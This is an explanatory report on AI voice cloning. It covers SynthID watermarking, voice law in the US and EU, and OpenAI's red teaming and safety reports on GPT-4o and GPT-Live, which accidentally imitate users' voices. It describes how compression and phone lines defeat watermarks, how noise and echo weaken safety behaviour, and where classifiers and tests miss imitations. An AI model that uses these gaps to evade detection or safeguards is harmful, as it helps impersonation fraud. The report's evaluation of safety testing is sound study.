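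OpenAI has added SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to supported GPT-Live audio since 31 July 2026. Anyone can check a supported audio file with OpenAI's public verification tool, and developers can build the check into their own software. ElevenLabs also uses SynthID. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether its other speech models add the watermark, though customers can use voices made from recordings with those models too.

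If the tool finds the watermark, that is good evidence that an OpenAI model generated at least part of the recording, but it doesn't show whether the person whose voice it resembles consented. Speech in a licensed actor's voice carries the same kind of mark as speech that someone steered towards sounding like a film star.

The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence. Suppose that fraudsters made 1,000 recordings, 700 with open-weight models that add no watermark and 300 with services that do. If compression and telephone lines destroy the watermark in 20% of the marked recordings, the detector finds 240. The other 760 are just as fake, but the detector finds nothing in them. (All of these numbers are invented.)

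Google DeepMind designed SynthID's audio watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rates for clean or altered files. In an independent study, *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine other audio watermarking schemes against a wide range of distortions, and none survived all of them. SynthID may be more robust, but showing this would require a public test with the same distortions.

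Telephone calls are an important case for such a test because impersonators often use them and a traditional line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. Any part of the watermark outside that range is lost. Even if the watermark survives, it won't warn the accounts clerk in time unless the phone or network checks for it during the call. It is more useful to a bank, a journalist or the police, who can examine a recording afterwards.

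### The law on voices

US law on voices is mostly state law, and it protects famous people best. In *Midler v. Ford*, a jury awarded Bette Midler $400,000 over an imitation of her voice in a car commercial. The rule from that case would help a film star whose voice a company deliberately copied for an advertisement, but a finance director would struggle to show that their voice is widely known. The rule also doesn't cover accidental resemblance, which could happen with prompt-to-voice.

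Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice and covers simulations as well as recordings. It also applies to companies that distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general cloning service can argue that most of its customers copy voices lawfully, so much will depend on how "primary purpose" is interpreted. The Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify violated the act.

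*Lehrman v. Lovo* concerns the alleged use of voice recordings for purposes the speakers had not agreed to. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. They say that the buyers promised to use the recordings only for research or test scripts, and that Lovo, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports test, turned them into synthetic voices and sold access to them. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed a contract claim and their claims under the state's publicity and consumer protection laws to proceed. He dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, including the claim that imitating a voice infringes copyright in the recordings. The decision did not determine whether Lovo was liable.

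The case shows why a consent recording should include how the company will use the voice. OpenAI's consent sentence mentions a synthetic voice model but doesn't specify which customer will use it, for what purpose or for how long, so the customer has to settle those points in a contract with the speaker. New York's publicity law requires written consent for commercial use of a person's voice, so a spoken sentence may not be enough there.

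A national law would reduce the differences between states. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and would require online platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint. Sharma and colleagues still listed it as a bill in April 2026, and the software company Fora Soft described it as advancing in Congress that October. Sharma and colleagues expect celebrities to have more resources than other people to get copies removed. In one incident they cite, a school athletic director used a cloned voice to attribute racist statements to the school's principal, who was not famous and had no film studio's support.

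Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 give providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, which leaves room for dispute about how much compression or editing it must survive.

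The act exempts many open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from Article 50's marking requirement. A developer who releases an open-weight cloning model in the EU may therefore have to build in a watermark, even though a user could remove it. Article 50 doesn't require the speaker's consent, so a provider can comply by marking a voice cloned without it.

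## What red teams and developers' safety reports have found

Most public evidence about unintended voice imitation comes from the companies that build the models. OpenAI has published two safety reports on its voice systems, one on GPT-4o in August 2024 and one on GPT-Live in July 2026. The reports measured different things, so it is hard to tell from them whether the problem has become rarer.

### The GPT-4o red teaming

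OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who between them spoke 45 languages. Their fields included linguistics, biometrics, law and child safety. They tested the model from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single-turn and multi-turn |
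| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Multi-turn, in real time |

The testers looked for new risks and tried to defeat the controls as OpenAI built them. Impersonation and copyright were both among their topics.

A test needs several turns to detect a voice that changes during a conversation, though one turn can be enough to detect a model answering in the tester's voice. Testers used an internal tool until the last phase, when they talked to the model through the app, as customers would. OpenAI hasn't said in which phase the model produced the "No!" recording. It said the weakness remained in the model, so training at most reduced it. OpenAI published scores for an early version and the released version on refusing to identify speakers, but no such comparison for voice imitation, so nobody outside the company can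 tell how much the training helped.

OpenAI turned some of the testers' findings into measurements by writing a pass-or-fail criterion for a type of failure and having people or an automatic grader apply it to a set of examples. It also reused testers' recordings to check whether a control worked for many voices. In one case, recordings in several languages showed that the voice output classifier worked better in some languages than in others.

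The classifier's published results combine all languages other than English in one row. According to a footnote, the figures come from a sample of roughly the 20 most-spoken languages. The red teamers spoke 45 languages, so the figures cover fewer than half of those languages. The combined precision could also be high even if the classifier did very poorly in one language. If 19 languages had a precision of 0.98 and one had 0.40, and each produced the same number of alarms, the overall precision would still be about 0.95, which is the figure OpenAI reported.

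### What synthetic speech and transcripts miss

For its larger tests, OpenAI mostly converted existing text evaluations into speech. Voice Engine read each question aloud, GPT-4o answered in speech, and a grader scored a transcript of the answer. This let OpenAI reuse thousands of questions without recording anyone, but it acknowledged several weaknesses in the method.

Synthetic questions may not resemble what users send. OpenAI said that differences in intonation, background noise and cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time) could change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for voice imitation, because OpenAI had linked some instances to coughs and to nearly inaudible messages from noisy places, and trivia questions read by a text-to-speech program include neither.

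OpenAI also noted that a transcript would not capture an unexpected output voice. It therefore evaluated the audio directly in its voice-cloning tests and suggested using classifiers alongside transcripts elsewhere. If OpenAI searched a large set of recordings for imitations using only its voice output classifier, it would overlook any the classifier missed, so people would also have to listen to a random sample of the recordings that passed.

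The transcript scores are also uncertain, because the PDF and web editions of the GPT-4o report have the same date but give different figures. The PDF gives the share of answers that avoided unsafe content as 95% in text and 93% in speech, while the web edition gives 99% and 100%. Both editions support OpenAI's conclusion that refusals learned in text carry over to speech, but they differ on whether speech did slightly worse or better than text.

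OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that low sound quality, noise, echoes and interruptions, including accidental ones, weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour. It gave no figures, and listed this among the problems for which its countermeasures were still at an early stage.

These observations concern safety behaviour in general, so they don't show that noise or echo makes a model copy voices. Echo plausibly could, because when a phone's microphone picks up the assistant's own speech, the model receives the preset voice as part of the user's audio. This could weaken the association between that voice and the assistant's role. A developer could easily test this by playing the same conversations to the model with and without an echo and counting the replies in the wrong voice.

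### The GPT-Live report

OpenAI had internal and external testers try GPT-Live without the surrounding programs that can interrupt or end a conversation. The first round took place before any safety training, to establish a baseline, and two more followed as OpenAI added safeguards. The topics included impersonation, speaker identification, scams, childlike voices and "audio-specific perturbations", which presumably means noise, echo and similar disturbances.

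Testing without the classifier is a better way to study the model itself, because when a classifier ends a conversation, the tester can't hear what the model would have said next. Starting before safety training also shows which problems that training needs to address. The early findings led OpenAI to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It judged the model "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation.

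OpenAI didn't publish how many people took part, how many conversations they had or which languages they spoke. A small test could easily miss a rare fault. If the model imitated the user's voice in one conversation out of 1,000, testers who held 300 conversations would have a 74% chance of never hearing it (0.999³⁰⁰).

The result may also cover only requests for imitation, and a model that refuses all of them may still start speaking in the tester's own voice after a cough.

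The number of imitations that users hear depends on both the model and the classifier:

Share of conversations with an audible imitation = r × m

Here r is the share of conversations in which the model imitates someone, and m is the share of those imitations that the classifier misses. This ignores any copied speech a user may briefly hear before the classifier acts. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its classifier caught every imitation in its tests, which puts m close to zero, but it described r only as "rare". In 2026, it made a favourable statement, without a figure, that may refer to r, and it reported nothing about m.

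Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o imitated the user in one conversation out of 1,000 and the classifier missed 1% of these cases. Users would hear an imitation in one conversation out of 100,000. If GPT-Live imitated the user in only one conversation out of 20,000 but had no voice classifier, users would hear imitations five times as often, even though the model produced them 20 times less often.

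OpenAI may still run such a classifier. The GPT-Live report describes checks on the user's input and the model's output, but it doesn't mention a program that compares the output with the selected voice. The launch announcement mentions safeguards to stop GPT-Live from imitating real people but doesn't explain them.

The numbers OpenAI did publish measure what the model says. One set of tests used recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2024 method. On requests about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 gave a safe answer in 97% of cases, compared with 74% for Advanced Voice Mode. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 82% and Advanced Voice Mode 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI built these tests around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not yet handled well, which puts the older system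 at a disadvantage.

The same recordings would suit a test of voice imitation, since they presumably have the coughs, traffic noise and poor microphone quality that synthetic questions lack. OpenAI would only need to compare the voice in each answer with the selected voice and the user's voice.

### Why GPT-Live's report has so little on imitation

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-Live than about GPT-4o. The GPT-Live report is five pages long and leaves out subjects that the GPT-4o report covered, including singing and copyright. It is unclear whether the model also improved, and if so, whether the improvement came from its architecture or its training data.

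A full-duplex model could be less likely to imitate users because it has no end-of-turn marker to miss. If this is what protects GPT-Live, coughs and cut-off sentences should make a turn-based model with the same training imitate users more often, but should not have that effect on GPT-Live. However, the architecture can't be a complete safeguard, because Kuzmin and colleagues could recognise the user from the internal states of both full-duplex models they examined.

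*Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) includes a small experiment meant to isolate the effect of training data. It changes the training of Qwen3-Omni, a speech-to-speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba, while keeping the architecture the same. The unmodified model kept closely to its preset voice, Aiden. The similarity between its answers and the average of that voice was 0.993 for text questions and 0.994 for spoken ones.

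The researchers then used a small add-on to the network, trained on new recordings, to teach the model one voice for English and another for Chinese. The new versions used the correct voice for text questions and spoken Chinese questions. When the questions were spoken in English, similarity to the intended English voice fell from 0.995 to 0.81 for one speaker and 0.74 for another. In one set of tests, 59 of 60 answers to these questions were closest to the Chinese speaker's voice.

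After a modest amount of further training, with no change to its basic design, a model with a stable voice became unstable and drifted into another voice from the training data. Adding some spoken questions to the training data didn't fix this, and neither did training for longer. The fault appeared only when the question was spoken, so a test with typed questions would have missed it. The result doesn't show that the model copied its user.

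The Qwen experiment is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's July judgement for later versions of GPT-Live. OpenAI has since opened the model to custom voices and released GPT-Live-1.1. If it adds custom voices by giving the model a sample instead of training it further, the experiment is less relevant, but the custom voices and the new version each call for a new test.

OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by running GPT-4o and GPT-Live, both without a classifier, through the same noisy conversations and publishing how often each used the wrong voice. A lower rate for GPT-Live would show that it had improved. Repeating the test on GPT-Live before and after its voice training would then show how much the training contributed.

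### What developers have published

The table compares public statements by OpenAI, Kyutai and Google. "Tested and reported" means the developer published a result, and "described but not measured" means the developer explained a rule or control without showing how well it works.

| Developer and system | Voice imitation | Protected audio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | Classifier tested and reported; no rate for the model itself | Refusals, filters and singing ban described but not measured |
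| OpenAI, GPT-Live (2026) | Red teaming reported without numbers; safeguards described but not measured | Not mentioned |
| Kyutai, Moshi (2024) | Tested and reported: 1.3% of segments closer to the other speaker's voice | Tested and reported for one frequent spoken passage |
| Google, usage policy (2024) and Lyria 3 (2026) | Ban on deceptive impersonation described but not measured | Filters on generated music described but not measured |

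Kyutai is by far the smallest of these organisations, but it published the only figure for how often a model's voice came closer to the other speaker's than to its own, and the only memorisation test with results. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's capacity to repeat content from its training data, but its report gives no result.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Moshi is a research model described in a scientific paper. A company that runs a commercial service has reasons to withhold details that would help people get around its controls. This concern could justify keeping the classifier's threshold secret, but it is hard to see how publishing an imitation rate would help an attacker.

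Google's entries say little about its conversational models, since one is a rule for users and the other concerns a music generator.

### Independent tests

No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a deployed speech-to-speech product unintentionally imitates its users' voices. Such a test would be difficult for outsiders to run. If a call ends suddenly, they can't tell whether a classifier caught an imitation, raised a false alarm or reacted to something else. They would also need many conversations to find a rare fault.

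*VoiceAssistant-Eval* comes closest to testing how models respond to requests to imitate particular people, through a role-play task that rewards copying a character's voice. It tested 22 models, but there is no published similarity score for GPT-4o-Audio, the only proprietary one.

The benchmark could easily be used to test for imitation too. Its researchers used the characters' recordings as voice samples when they synthesised spoken questions for the other tasks, so they know whose voice many of the questions are in. Comparing each answer in those tasks with the voice used for the question would show whether any of the models tend to copy the user. The test would still leave out the noise that OpenAI associated with imitation, because the synthetic questions are clean.

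*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o's voice mode was worse than most of the comparison models at detecting machine-generated speech. On a task of recognising fraudulent robocalls, it scored 100% on two collections of recordings and 15.8% on a third. These results are a reason not to rely on such a model to judge whether a recording is genuine, but they don't show which voice it answers in.

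The best independent evidence on voice stability comes from open models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, ran 90 simulated conversations with each of four full-duplex models. A language model wrote the user's replies to the tested model, and a text-to-speech program read them aloud. The conversations covered everyday subjects such as cooking and house plants, and were meant to last ten minutes.

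The researchers computed a speaker embedding from the model's first minute of speech and compared each later minute with it. The table gives the similarity at the start and end of the measured period. Conversations ended early if the model stopped responding, and some others had too little speech to score, so the last column shows how many remained.

| Model | Second minute | Last measured minute | Conversations in the last figure |
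|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.734 (tenth) | 27 |
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.560 (ninth) | 11 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.284 (tenth) | 49 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.234 (tenth) | 12 |

The lowest similarity figures partly reflect a general breakdown in the speech. By the tenth minute, PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat produced speech that barely matched their own text output, and embeddings of garbled sound are a poor guide to the speaker's voice. But PersonaPlex's similarity had already fallen to 0.556 in the sixth minute, when its word error rate was only 12%. Its English was still mostly intelligible then, but its voice was noticeably different by this measure.

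Moshi's decline is compatible with its developers' finding that its voice stayed consistent as conversations went on, because they checked only whether it stayed closer to its opening voice than to the other speaker's.

Kim and colleagues did not compare the models' speech with the simulated user's voice, so their results establish drift but can't show whether any of it was imitation. The simulation also generates the user's audio, so they could check this by computing one more similarity score.

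The researchers' attempts to fix the drift are relevant to GPT-Live, which hands long calls to a fresh copy of the model with a shortened history. To create training data, they restarted each model after every short segment and gave it a written summary of the conversation. With these restarts, PersonaPlex's similarity over the ninth and tenth minutes was 0.604 instead of 0.337, and Raon-SpeechChat's was 0.812 instead of 0.520. The researchers also regenerated poor-quality segments, which somewhat inflates these figures. Still, the results suggest that a restart is more likely to steady a voice than to disturb it, provided the new copy receives the same instructions about which voice to use.

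Kim and colleagues then trained the models to behave in long conversations as they did in the short segments, and added a method that keeps about the last ten seconds in full detail and compresses everything earlier. With both changes, PersonaPlex still had a similarity of 0.587 after 20 minutes. Long conversations therefore don't have to ruin a model's voice, but developers have to test for the problem, and a red team will miss it if it holds only short conversations.

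Any of these tests would be more convincing with human listeners. *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) compared similarity scores from 11 speech models with people's judgements of whether two recordings had the same voice. The pairs included real recordings, cloned voices and blends of two speakers. The best model explained 61% as much of the variation in listeners' answers as a perfect model could have. One model with a 12% error rate in identifying speakers matched listeners' judgements as well as models with error rates below 2%.

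A program can therefore recognise speakers very accurately while its similarity scores still differ from people's judgements of which voices sound alike. An imitation rate based only on speaker embeddings could count replies that no user would hear as imitation and miss some in which users would immediately recognise their own voice.
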